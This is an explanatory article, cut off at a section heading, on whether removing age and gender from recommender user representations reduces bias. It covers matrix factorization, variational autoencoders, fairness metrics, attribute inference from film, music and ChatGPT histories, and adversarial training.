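# Whether removing age and gender from user representations removes bias in recommender systems

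## How recommenders describe users, and three meanings of bias

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person is most likely to want from a large catalogue of, for example, films, songs, products or job vacancies. Many of these systems turn what each user has watched, played, rated or bought into a list of numbers, called the user representation, and calculate recommendations from it. These numbers can reveal a user's age or gender even when nobody supplied either, and researchers have developed several methods to remove that information. Whether removing it makes a recommender less biased depends on how the representation works and on what "biased" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

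### From a viewing history to a list of numbers

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, divide recommenders into two families. Content filtering relies on profiles that somebody has to compile, such as the genre and cast of a film or a user's answers to a questionnaire. Collaborative filtering needs only past behaviour, and looks for patterns in who liked what. Its raw material is a table with one row per user and one column per item. Here is an invented one, with ratings from one to five stars:

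| | Braveheart | Lethal Weapon | Sense and Sensibility | The Color Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| User B | 5 | 5 | | 2 |
| User C | 2 | | 5 | |
| User D | | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Users A and C agree on the two films they have both rated, so A's five stars for *The Color Purple* and one star for *Lethal Weapon* are a reason to recommend the first film to C and not the second.

Matrix factorization gives every user and every film a short list of numbers (typically 20 to 100, according to Koren and colleagues). It predicts a rating from the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose user C's numbers are (−1, 0.5) and those of *The Color Purple* are (−1.2, 0.6). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the model predicts that C will rate the film 1.5 stars above its average. For *Lethal Weapon*, at (1,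 −0.4), the dot product is −1.2, so the predicted rating is 1.2 stars below that film's average.

A training algorithm learns the numbers from the table. It compares each known rating *r* with the current prediction *q·p*, where *q* is the film's list and *p* the user's, and adjusts both lists to shrink the error. Over all known ratings, it minimises the sum of (*r* − *q·p*)² plus a penalty on large values in *q* and *p*, which helps prevent the model from fitting the known ratings too closely.

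Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Koren and colleagues explained the idea with two made-up axes, one running from films "geared toward females" to films "geared toward males", the other from serious to escapist. When they factorized the Netflix Prize data, more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 anonymous customers, the result was similar. The first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience at one end, and more serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other. A customer's position on that axis describes their taste and also hints at their gender.

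Much of the work on removing attributes uses a newer design, the variational autoencoder, which *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) adapted to recommendation. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a user's whole row, rewritten as ones and zeros, into a latent vector, which had 200 numbers in the paper's main experiments. The decoder expands that vector into a probability for every item in the catalogue. Training adjusts both networks to place high probability on the items the user chose. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of some items lowers that of others.

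The model is called "variational" because the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each latent number, and during training the system draws the number at random from that distribution. A second term in the training objective, with an adjustable weight β, penalises distributions that are far from a standard bell curve. To recommend items, the system skips the random draw, uses the means as the latent vector, and ranks items by the decoder's scores.

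Here the latent vector is the user representation, and all the information about a user that reaches the decoder passes through it. That makes it a natural place to try to remove gender or age. The design also makes new users easier to handle, because a new user's history needs only one pass through the encoder and decoder, whereas matrix factorization normally has to fit a new set of numbers. Its accuracy has held up reasonably well. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) reproduced the published results on two of three datasets, with a large lead over methods that compare neighbouring users or items. On one of those two, however, an older linear method did better when the optimization and the evaluation used the same score.

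Converting ratings into ones and zeros requires choosing which ratings count as a one. Liang and colleagues kept only MovieLens film ratings of four stars or more. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, counted any rating as a one. Under their rule, user C's row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and two stars for *Braveheart* count the same as five for *Sense and Sensibility*. The data then record what people picked, whether or not they liked it.

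### Leaving the attribute out

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or race, that should not determine how someone is treated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness in Recommendation* that people disagree about which characteristics qualify, but that the term usually covers traits a person cannot freely choose.

The obvious way to keep such a trait from influencing a system is to withhold it. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) links the idea to disparate treatment, the US legal term for intentional discrimination and for decisions that rest explicitly on a protected attribute. Compliance is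 easy to audit because an inspector only has to read the list of inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this approach the "folk theory" of fair machine learning.

Removing an attribute from a model's inputs can leave proxies, which are permitted pieces of data that carry information about the attribute. Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour and never records race will overcharge that group. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer introduces this unfairness by leaving race out. A model that includes race removes the overcharge because it can separate the part of the colour preference associated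 with race from the part associated with aggression.

Long behavioural records contain many proxies for group membership. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which predates most of the recommender research, argued in the context of personalised advertising that after months or years of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history". Deleting the "sex" field from a Facebook profile, it argued, would almost surely not hide that a user is gay. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, report that researchers now widely disregard unawareness as a definition of fairness, though *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* notes that some researchers have defended it for certain settings.

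The standard rules out almost nothing in collaborative filtering. A model that learns only from a table of users and films has no gender column to delete, so it meets the standard without any work on fairness. It can still learn a factor that runs from "male" films to "female" ones.

### Three things people mean by bias

Job recommendation is the usual example of where this matters. Li and colleagues describe a system that disproportionately recommends low-paid jobs to some groups, and Vassøy and Langseth describe one that has learned from historical data to associate one gender with lower wages. A job site might, for example, learn from the vacancies people open and apply for. Someone could make three different complaints about such a site.

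- A classifier can tell from the user representations which users are women. The site lacks a **neutral representation**.
- Women's lists contain mostly care and office jobs, men's mostly engineering jobs. The site lacks **recommendation parity**.
- The vacancies that suit a man tend to stand near the top of his list, while those that suit a woman stand further down hers. The site has a **quality gap**.

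Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, link the choice between these goals to how far one trusts the data. Someone may think that career data exaggerate the difference between women's and men's preferences, because many historically gendered occupations are more balanced today. That person has reason to remove the difference from the representation. Where preferences do differ and have stayed stable, it may be more sensible to accept the data and check that the system works equally well for each group. This second approach can miss bias that is already in the data. If the site measures quality by past applications, and women seldom applied for engineering jobs because they seldom saw them, a list without engineering jobs will score well for women.

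All three complaints hold on the imaginary site, but one can hold without the others. Suppose every user's representation includes one number that is +1 for women and −1 for men, and every vacancy has a zero in the same position. A classifier could use that number to identify every user's gender correctly. But the number adds nothing to any dot product, so it doesn't affect the lists or their quality.

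A quality gap can also occur alone. Vassøy and colleagues include in their experiments a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everybody. On a job site where 70 new users are men looking for engineering jobs and 30 are women looking for nursing jobs, this baseline would list engineering jobs first because they are more popular. Everybody would receive the same list, and the system would hold no individual representation that could reveal anything, but the list would suit the men better.

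A case where the lists differ without either of the other problems is harder to construct. If a system calculates each list from the representation alone, and representations follow the same distribution among women and men, then the lists must follow the same distribution too. Vassøy and colleagues accept that, in principle, perfect neutrality should bring perfect parity. The lists can differ only if the system also uses other information. Recommenders usually do, because they leave out items the user has already interacted with, which they identify from the user's history rather than the representation. If women on the site have already applied for most of the nursing jobs, those jobs disappear from their lists and stay on the men's, even where the representations are the same. A filter on commuting distance could have a similar effect. Neither filter has to make the lists less useful for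 one group than for the other.

The argument that neutrality leads to parity also holds only if the neutrality is complete. Real methods leave some information about age and gender behind, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a partly cleaned representation will change the lists by any particular amount.

### Putting numbers on it

Researchers test whether a representation is neutral by training a classifier to predict the attribute from it and measuring how well the classifier does. One common score is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose a classifier rates how likely five users are to be women, and gives the two women 0.9 and 0.4 and the three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.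 Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1. An AUC well below 0.5 is not a sign of neutrality, because reversing the classifier's answers would turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8.

Vassøy and colleagues calculate two AUCs. Representation AUC uses predictions made from the user representation, and Recommendation AUC uses predictions made from the ranked list the user receives. In the +1 and −1 example above, Representation AUC would be 1 and Recommendation AUC would be about 0.5.

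The other common score is balanced accuracy, which corrects for groups of unequal size. MovieLens-1M contains 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so a classifier that labels every user a man is right for 72% of users without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct labels within each group. This classifier scores 0.5 because it is right for 100% of men and 0% of women. A classifier that correctly identifies 80% of men and 60% of women scores 0.7. The chance level is one divided by the number of categories, as *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) notes, so for four age bands it would be 0.25.

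The usual measure of recommendation quality is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Researchers hide part of a user's history, have the system rank the catalogue using the rest, and check where the hidden items appear. In the standard calculation, a hidden item at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points, which is 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a user's two hidden items appear at ranks one and three, the score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or 0.92.

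Suppose the job site shows everyone the same list, with the engineering job first and the nursing job second, and that each man is looking only for the engineering job and each woman only for the nursing job. The men's NDCG is 1 and the women's is 0.63, a quality gap of 0.37. Recall, a simpler measure of whether the item made the list at all, would be 1 for both groups. Differences between real systems are usually much smaller. On a larger MovieLens dataset, Liang and colleagues' variational autoencoder reached an NDCG of 0.426 over the top 100 places, against 0.386 for a version of matrix factorization, and that counted as a clear improvement.

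### The two datasets behind most of the evidence

Testing any of this requires data that contain both behaviour and demographics, and few public datasets do. Two of them recur throughout the research.

GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) contains 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined a film recommendation website in 2000, according to its accompanying notes. Each person rated at least 20 films, but about 95% of the possible pairs of person and film have no rating.

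LFM-2b covers music. Schedl, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *LFM-2b*, collected just over two billion listening events from 120,322 users of the platform Last.fm, from February 2005 to March 2020. Only some of those users have demographic details, so fairness studies work with subsets. Ganhör and colleagues used one with about 20,000 users and a random sample of tracks. Their counts for both datasets, after they removed rarely used items and inactive users, are as follows:

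| | MovieLens-1M | LFM-2b subset |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 19,972 |
| Men | 4,331 (72%) | 15,557 (78%) |
| Women | 1,709 (28%) | 4,415 (22%) |
| Items | 3,416 films | 99,639 tracks |
| Interactions | 999,611 | 2,829,503 |
| Women's share of interactions | 25% | 16% |

The last row matters for the quality gap because a model has less data on women's tastes unless researchers compensate. Women are a minority of users in both datasets and account for an even smaller share of the interactions, because the average woman in them rated fewer films and played fewer of the sampled tracks than the average man.

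The demographic labels are weak. MovieLens users volunteered theirs, and GroupLens did not check them. DDMAL's *The Music Listening Histories Dataset (MLHD)*, which documents another collection of Last.fm data, explains that the platform asks new members for gender and year of birth but lets them decline. People who choose to answer may differ from those who do not. LFM-2b has a "neutral" code for gender alongside male and female, but Ganhör and colleagues' experiments cover only men and women, a limitation they acknowledge. Vassøy and colleagues likewise reduce age in MovieLens to two groups, the smaller with 23.6% of users. A method that hides which of two groups a person belongs to may still reveal age differences within each group.

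Johannes Kepler University Linz's *LFM-2b Dataset* page no longer offers the data for download because of license issues, which makes the music results harder for newcomers to repeat.

Finally, both datasets are about leisure. The usual argument for removing gender from a recommender is about jobs and wages, but most of the measurements are about films and songs, where a difference between women's and men's lists may be harmless or even welcome. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether a method hides gender and how much it reduces accuracy, but not whether it would give women better job recommendations, because the data include no vacancies, applications or salaries.

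## How viewing and listening histories reveal age and gender

A viewing history usually contains many films that are slightly more common in men's histories than in women's, or the reverse. One film is seldom enough to determine the user's gender, but a classifier can add up the small differences, so the films together are a better proxy for gender than any one of them.

### How weak clues add up

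In MovieLens-1M, 28.3% of users are women. Before anyone looks at a user's history, the odds that the user is a woman are therefore 0.283 to 0.717, or 0.39. If 12% of women and 10% of men have rated a hypothetical film, it is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a woman's history. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, finding the film in the user's history multiplies the odds by 1.2. This gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32%.

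A second film with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 1.2 again, as long as the two clues are independent. Among women, those who have seen the first film must be no more likely than the others to have seen the second, and the same must hold among men. Repeating the step gives these results:

| Films found in the history | Odds multiplied by | Odds of a woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 28% |
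| 1 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 15 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 86% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 15.1 | 94% |

Deleting five of the twenty films therefore leaves the probability at about 86%. Lowering it to 50% would take fifteen deletions. A rule that removed only strongly gendered films would delete none of the twenty, because a film seen by 12% of women and 10% of men doesn't look gendered.

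Logistic regression, the classifier that many of these studies use, works similarly. It learns a weight for each film, adds up the weights of the films in a history, and converts the total into a probability. If the clues were independent, the ideal weight would be close to the logarithm of the film's ratio, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios. A recommender does something similar even though it isn't trained to predict gender. It fits a user's numbers to the whole history, so twenty films that each lean slightly in the same direction can together shift the user's position far along one axis.

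Predictions from real histories are much less certain than 94%, partly because the clues conflict and overlap. If twelve of the twenty films lean towards women and eight lean equally far towards men, eight from each side cancel out, and the remaining four give a 45% probability that the user is a woman. If all twenty lean towards women but belong to five series of four, and anyone who watches one film in a series watches the other three, the history holds only five separate clues. The probability is then 50%, although a calculation that assumed independence would still give 94%. A classifier also has to estimate every ratio from data, and its estimate will be poor for a film that only thirty people have rated.

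### Inferring gender from film ratings

In some of the earliest work on this, *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender could infer users' gender from their ratings alone if a relatively small number of other users had disclosed their own. Its logistic regression classified 80.2% of MovieLens-1M users correctly. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) did not have the original code, so they rebuilt the experiment for *BlurM(or)e*. They got 76% accuracy, or 81% after they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

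The original classifier beat always answering "man" by less than nine percentage points, which makes the inference look weaker than it is. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, repeated the task with classifiers that penalized errors on women, the smaller group, more heavily, and reported results for men and women separately. A support vector machine correctly identified 79.6% of men and 81.0% of women, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was about 0.80. Another classifier, XGBoost, had an overall accuracy only 2.4 points lower but correctly identified just 60.3% of women, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72.

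The films a user rates reveal much about the user's gender, even without the scores. In the *BlurMe* experiments, a simple classifier given only which films each user had rated reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression that also used the scores. Converting ratings into ones and zeros, as many recommenders do, is therefore unlikely to hide gender.

Strucks and colleagues also found that many films indicated one gender or the other, and that their classifier did not improve with further ratings once a user had supplied 200. One would expect this if the films give overlapping evidence, since a new rating then mostly repeats information from earlier ones. A recommender can also infer a user's gender sooner by choosing which items it asks the user to rate. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) presents an attack that uses this method to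 learn what users have not disclosed.

### What genres add

Roy and colleagues examined how far familiar ideas about "men's films" and "women's films" explain these results. They surveyed people in English and Chinese between November 2023 and March 2024, and kept 630 responses after discarding 47 from people who had not engaged with the questions. Participants rated how much they liked each of 21 genres. They call the resulting differences gender stereotypes, although participants reported their own tastes rather than their beliefs about what men or women like.

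The researchers then used the answers to predict each participant's gender. Someone who strongly liked action films had 5.4 times the odds of being a man as someone who did not like them at all but gave the same other answers. For war films the figure was 4.9. Liking adventure, comedy, crime or horror was also associated with being a man, while liking family, animation, romance or drama was associated with being a woman. Roy and colleagues had expected fantasy to be a male genre, but found no significant difference.

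These figures are rough. Strong liking for family films multiplied the odds of being a woman by 6.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 33. The researchers recruited participants through social media and email, and nearly half were students and another quarter were teachers. The paper also says men prefer action films 5.42 times more than women do, but 5.42 is an odds ratio, which doesn't measure that.

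In the second part of the study, the researchers counted how often the "male" and "female" genres occurred among the films each user had rated, and gave the classifiers these two totals as well as the ratings. They repeated the test on Yahoo!Movie, a dataset where each user has rated far fewer films. The scores are averages over ten rounds of training and testing.

| Dataset and classifier | AUC, ratings only | AUC, with genre totals | Accuracy, ratings only | Accuracy, with genre totals |
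|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MovieLens-1M, support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Yahoo!Movie, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Yahoo!Movie, support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The genre totals helped only a little on MovieLens, where the ratings already contained most of the same information. They helped more on Yahoo!Movie, probably because genres let a classifier learn something from a film that few people have rated.

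Genre alone is a poor predictor of gender. Roy and colleagues report that 74.5% of MovieLens users fit the stereotype, meaning that men rated at least as many "male" genres as "female" ones, and women the reverse. They take this as evidence that the data are highly stereotyped. But guessing gender by this rule would be right for at most 74.5% of users, less than three percentage points better than guessing that everyone is a man. On Yahoo!Movie, where 71.1% of users are men, it would be right for at most 72.5%. The classifiers that used individual films did much better, so most of the patterns they picked up must be finer than genre.

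Results for music vary more. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) found that gender was hard to infer from LFM-2B-100k, a sample of Last.fm listening, even before any attempt to hide it, and easier to infer from MovieLens-1M. But in *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), Cecconello, Conti and colleagues built a tool that predicts age, gender, country, smoking and drinking habits, and personality from people's public playlists on streaming services. It beat earlier methods on 9 of 15 attributes. How much a history reveals evidently depends on the sample and on the data available to the classifier, which in the playlist study included how people sort songs into playlists.

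### A gender direction in podcast recommendations

The studies described so far predicted gender from the history itself. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for gender in the numbers that a working recommender had learned. The researchers, all at Spotify, examined a neural network that picks candidate podcasts for each user, which a later part of the system then ranks. Like matrix factorization, the network gives every user and every podcast a list of numbers, or vector. The researchers trained it twice, once with the user's gender among its inputs and once without, and compared the two versions using 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and 31,181 English-language podcasts. Because the groups were equal in size, guessing a user's gender at random would be right half the time.

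They then looked for a "gender direction", a line through the space of vectors along which men and women differ. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average of the men's vectors from the average of the women's. In an invented case with two numbers per user, if the average woman is at (0.1, 0.3) and the average man at (0.6, 0.2), the direction from men to women is (−0.5, 0.1). The researchers measured how closely podcast vectors align with this direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A true-crime podcast at (−0.2, 0.4) would score 0.61, and a sports podcast at (0.4, 0.3) would score −0.67.

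Averages can hide differences among users, so Beattie and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate 6,000 women from 6,000 men, and used its weights as the direction. They trained two more classifiers on only the most typical users, as ranked by the first method. In another approach, they paired women with men at random and extracted the main pattern in the differences between them. To check that each direction was related to gender, they tested whether women and men scored differently along it, whether users lined up with it more than with a random direction, and whether real users lined up with it more than random vectors did. Every direction passed all three tests except the one from random pairs, which failed the last.

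The classifier trained on the 12,000 users correctly identified the gender of 99.3% of users outside its training data when gender was among the inputs. Its accuracy was still about 83% when gender was removed (the paper gives both 82.2% and 82.9%).

To see whether the podcasts carried gender too, the researchers chose true crime, which has a mostly female audience, and sports, which has a mostly male one. They gave each podcast a score, its average cosine similarity to the women's vectors minus its average similarity to the men's. They added up the scores within each genre and took the difference between the two totals:

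| | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| True crime, total score | 90.9 | 74.0 |
| Sports, total score | −521.3 | −406.6 |
| Difference between the genres | 612.3 | 480.6 |
| Difference relative to the spread of scores | 1.81 | 1.78 |

The difference between the totals fell by 22% but remained statistically significant. The last row is more telling because it divides the gap between the two genres' average scores by how widely the scores vary, and this ratio hardly changed. Removing gender shrank the scores in general but left the two genres almost as far apart relative to that variation. The result also depends on the measure used. After the removal, true crime's association with women rose from 0.132 to 0.182 along the direction from the main classifier but fell slightly along the direction from the simple averages.

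In another test, the researchers used podcast vectors instead of user vectors. They averaged the vectors of three top podcasts from each person's listening history and trained a classifier to predict gender from the result. It was right 83.2% of the time with vectors from the first version of the recommender and 82.9% with those from the second. But with the second version, errors on women fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while errors on men rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

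The two accuracy results suggest that dropping the gender input removed the near-certain label that the input itself had put into the user vectors. Accuracy then fell to about the level that a classifier can reach from three podcasts, and stayed there. Beattie and colleagues call removing the input a "superficial" remedy but consider it a reasonable first step. They point out that companies often reuse such vectors as inputs to other models. A team that keeps gender out of its own system can therefore still introduce it by using the podcast vectors.

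The researchers chose podcasts partly because podcast listening is known to differ by gender, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. They also leave open whether the effect needs correcting. The system is meant to recommend sports podcasts to people who like sport, and the researchers think the harm would come from steering people towards gendered listening they would not otherwise have chosen.

### Working backwards from the recommendations

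Someone with no access to a user's history or vectors may still see the user's recommendations, for instance when the user shares them online. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tested how much these reveal. They had a recommender produce a list of 20 items for each user, and trained classifiers on the lists of people whose attributes they knew. They tested four settings, which differed in the information available. In the first, the classifier received only the items' identification numbers. In the second, it received the recommender's own vectors for the items, and in the third, vectors that a language model had made from the items' titles. In the fourth, Zhang and Liu also used other users' histories to build an imitation of the recommender. In the third and fourth settings, they added similar items to each list.

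The next table compares the best results on MovieLens-1M with the score from always guessing the largest group. The larger gender group is men, and the largest of the seven age bands is 25 to 34, with 2,096 of the 6,040 users.

| What the classifier had | Gender, accuracy | Age, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always names the largest group) | 0.717 | 0.347 |
| Item numbers | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| The recommender's item vectors | 0.738 | 0.373 |
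| Vectors made from titles | 0.739 | 0.412 |
| Titles and other users' histories | 0.764 | 0.465 |

The paper presents 0.764 as high accuracy for gender, but that is less than five percentage points better than labelling every user a man. Accuracy for age is lower, but it is the stronger result because it is almost twelve points above its baseline. With item numbers alone, no classifier beat the baseline for gender, and the weakest, a decision tree, was right for only about 60% of users.

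Because the groups are so unequal in size, a list may be informative even when the score is below the baseline. Balanced accuracy or AUC would show whether it is. The current figures show that a recommendation list carries some information about age and, with enough outside help, a little about gender. Zhang and Liu also attacked a recommender designed to conceal gender. Their best accuracy there was 0.739, so their lead over the baseline shrank by more than half.

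### Language models as guessers

Every classifier described so far needed users whose age or gender was already known. A large language model doesn't, because it has learned associations between tastes and kinds of people from its training text. *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) tested whether such models could infer shoppers' gender from their purchase histories. They did so with "moderate precision", and their explanations often relied on stereotypes. When the researchers told the models to avoid bias, the answers became vaguer and often named no gender.

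A language model can use similar reasoning to guess gender from films. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) uses such guesses to fill in attributes that a fairness method needs but the data lack. In one sample answer, the model infers that a user is probably a woman, citing the "strong female protagonists" of *Erin Brockovich*, *Mulan* and *Run Lola Run* and a taste for romantic musicals.

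*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the most detailed recent measurement, though it mainly concerns conversations. Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or similar details, and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to infer these details from the rest. They scored the answers with weighted F1, which combines the share of each group's members that the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct, then averages across groups by size. The score was 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four bands. Most of the information about gender was present in the first 5% of a history.

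Weighted F1 can hide failures on small groups because it counts large groups more heavily. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found that it tended to associate technical topics with men and contemporary interests with young people. It is therefore more likely to mislabel a woman who writes software than a man who does.

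For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google searches and YouTube search and watch histories. They found that ChatGPT logs exposed people to a comparable degree. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for inferring age, education and voting preference. The group contained 174 men and 38 women, so always guessing "man" would be right for 82% of them.

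## Removing an attribute by adversarial training

Withholding gender from a recommender does not keep it out of the user representation, because the user's history contains information about it. Adversarial training addresses this during training by pairing the recommender with an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict the protected attribute from the user representation. The recommender is trained to keep its recommendations good while changing the representation to make the adversary's predictions worse. Vassøy and Langseth's survey gives neutral representation its own category, partly because so many methods aim for it.

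### Two losses and a minus sign

Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For matrix factorization, the recommender's loss is the sum of squared rating errors plus a penalty on large values. The adversary's loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. If the adversary assigns a 90% probability to "woman" for a user who is a woman, its loss is 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.3.

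Both losses depend on the user representation. For each loss, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if each number in the representation rose. Ordinary training takes a small step against the gradient, so the loss falls. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, which they believed to be the first use of the idea in recommender systems, update a user's representation *p* as follows:

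*p* ← *p* − α × (gradient of the recommender's loss − λ × gradient of the adversary's loss)

α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ sets how much the adversary's gradient contributes. The minus sign in front of λ reverses the usual direction, so the step raises the adversary's loss. If several attributes each have an adversary, the adversaries' gradients are added. The films' representations and the adversary's weights follow the ordinary update rule. The adversary therefore keeps improving, and the user representation has to keep changing to raise the adversary's loss.

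Programmers implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues introduced to help classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of data. The layer sits between the representation and the adversary. It passes the representation through unchanged when the system makes a prediction, but multiplies the gradients coming back from the adversary by −λ. One standard training procedure can then update everything at once, and the layer has no effect on the finished recommender. The technique is still in use; for example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses it in a network that predicts hiring scores.

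An invented example shows what λ does. A woman has the representation (0.5, 1.0). The adversary doubles the first number, ignores the second, and arrives at a 73% probability that she is a woman. Raising the first number would make it more confident, so its gradient is (−0.54, 0). Raising either number would improve her recommendations, and the recommender's gradient is (−0.2, −0.3). With α at 0.1, a single update moves the second number to 1.03 whatever λ is, but the first number depends on it:

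| λ | First number after the update | Adversary's probability that she is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 72% |
| 10 | −0.02 | 49% |
| 100 | −4.86 | under 0.1% |

When λ is 0, the adversary has no influence and the system is an ordinary recommender. A negative λ would train the representation to reveal gender as well as to recommend films. When λ is 1, the update improves the recommendations slightly less than it would at 0, and slightly lowers the adversary's confidence. When λ is 10, one update is enough to reduce the adversary's predictions to chance.

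The last row is a failure, although it looks like the greatest success. If the same update moves women far to one side and men far to the other, a newly trained classifier only has to learn which group is on which side. To hide gender, the two groups must overlap so that no classifier can separate them.

### The first results on films

Resheff and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-1M. Their recommender, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, learns to rank films a user has watched above films the user has not. They attached one adversary for gender and another for seven age bands, and tried user representations of 10, 20 and 50 numbers. To measure the recommender's accuracy, they hid the last film each user had watched and counted how often it appeared in the user's top ten recommendations.

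The table gives their results, in percent, for the smallest and largest representations. Always guessing the largest group again gives baselines of 71.7% for gender and 34.7% for age.

| λ | Gender (10 numbers) | Age (10) | Hidden film found (10) | Gender (50 numbers) | Age (50) | Hidden film found (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 41.3 | 3.05 | 77.8 | 44.9 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 74.2 | 36.3 | 2.76 | 74.3 | 36.5 | 2.38 |
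| 0.1 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 2.88 | 72.2 | 34.6 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 71.7 | 34.5 | 2.43 | 86.0 | 70.3 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 34.3 | 2.67 | 74.3 | 52.7 | 2.15 |

With 10 numbers and λ at 0.1, the accuracy of both predictions fell to the baseline. The share of hidden films found fell from 3.05% to 2.88%, which Resheff and colleagues call a small sacrifice. That drop is about ten of the 6,040 users, too few to measure the loss well. The model with λ at 0.01, which removed less, did worse than the one at 0.1. With 20 numbers, the share fell more clearly, by about a third, from 3.00% to 2.04%.

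With 50 numbers and λ at 1, the method made gender predictable for 86% of users and age for 70%, both far above the figures for the untreated recommender. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high and that training diverged, perhaps as in the bottom row of the invented example. The accuracy of the recommendations did not reveal the failure, because the system found exactly as many hidden films at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.1, where removal had nearly worked.

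The researchers also trained several other kinds of classifier on one of the cleaned representations (10 numbers, λ = 1). None beat the baseline accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is encouraging, but accuracy near the baseline doesn't rule out a leak, and the paper reports neither balanced accuracy nor AUC.

### Why removal might also be fair

Resheff and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy, but they argue that the method also helps with fairness. Because deleting gender from a model's inputs leaves proxies such as occupation, they think the ultimate solution is to ensure that the model contains no information about gender, so that none can affect its decisions.

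Resheff and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not guarantee that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg had found in 2018 that other classifiers could still recover demographic details from text representations even when the adversary used in training could not. Resheff and colleagues therefore advise testing any cleaned representation with additional classifiers. They also prove that recommendations above a certain quality must carry some information about any attribute that strongly affects taste.

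Even completely removing an attribute does not necessarily close a gap in recommendation quality between groups, and the experiments did not compare women's recommendations with men's. The method also needs the attribute during training, so a company has to collect the genders of at least some users to remove gender from its user representations.

### Adversarial training in a variational autoencoder

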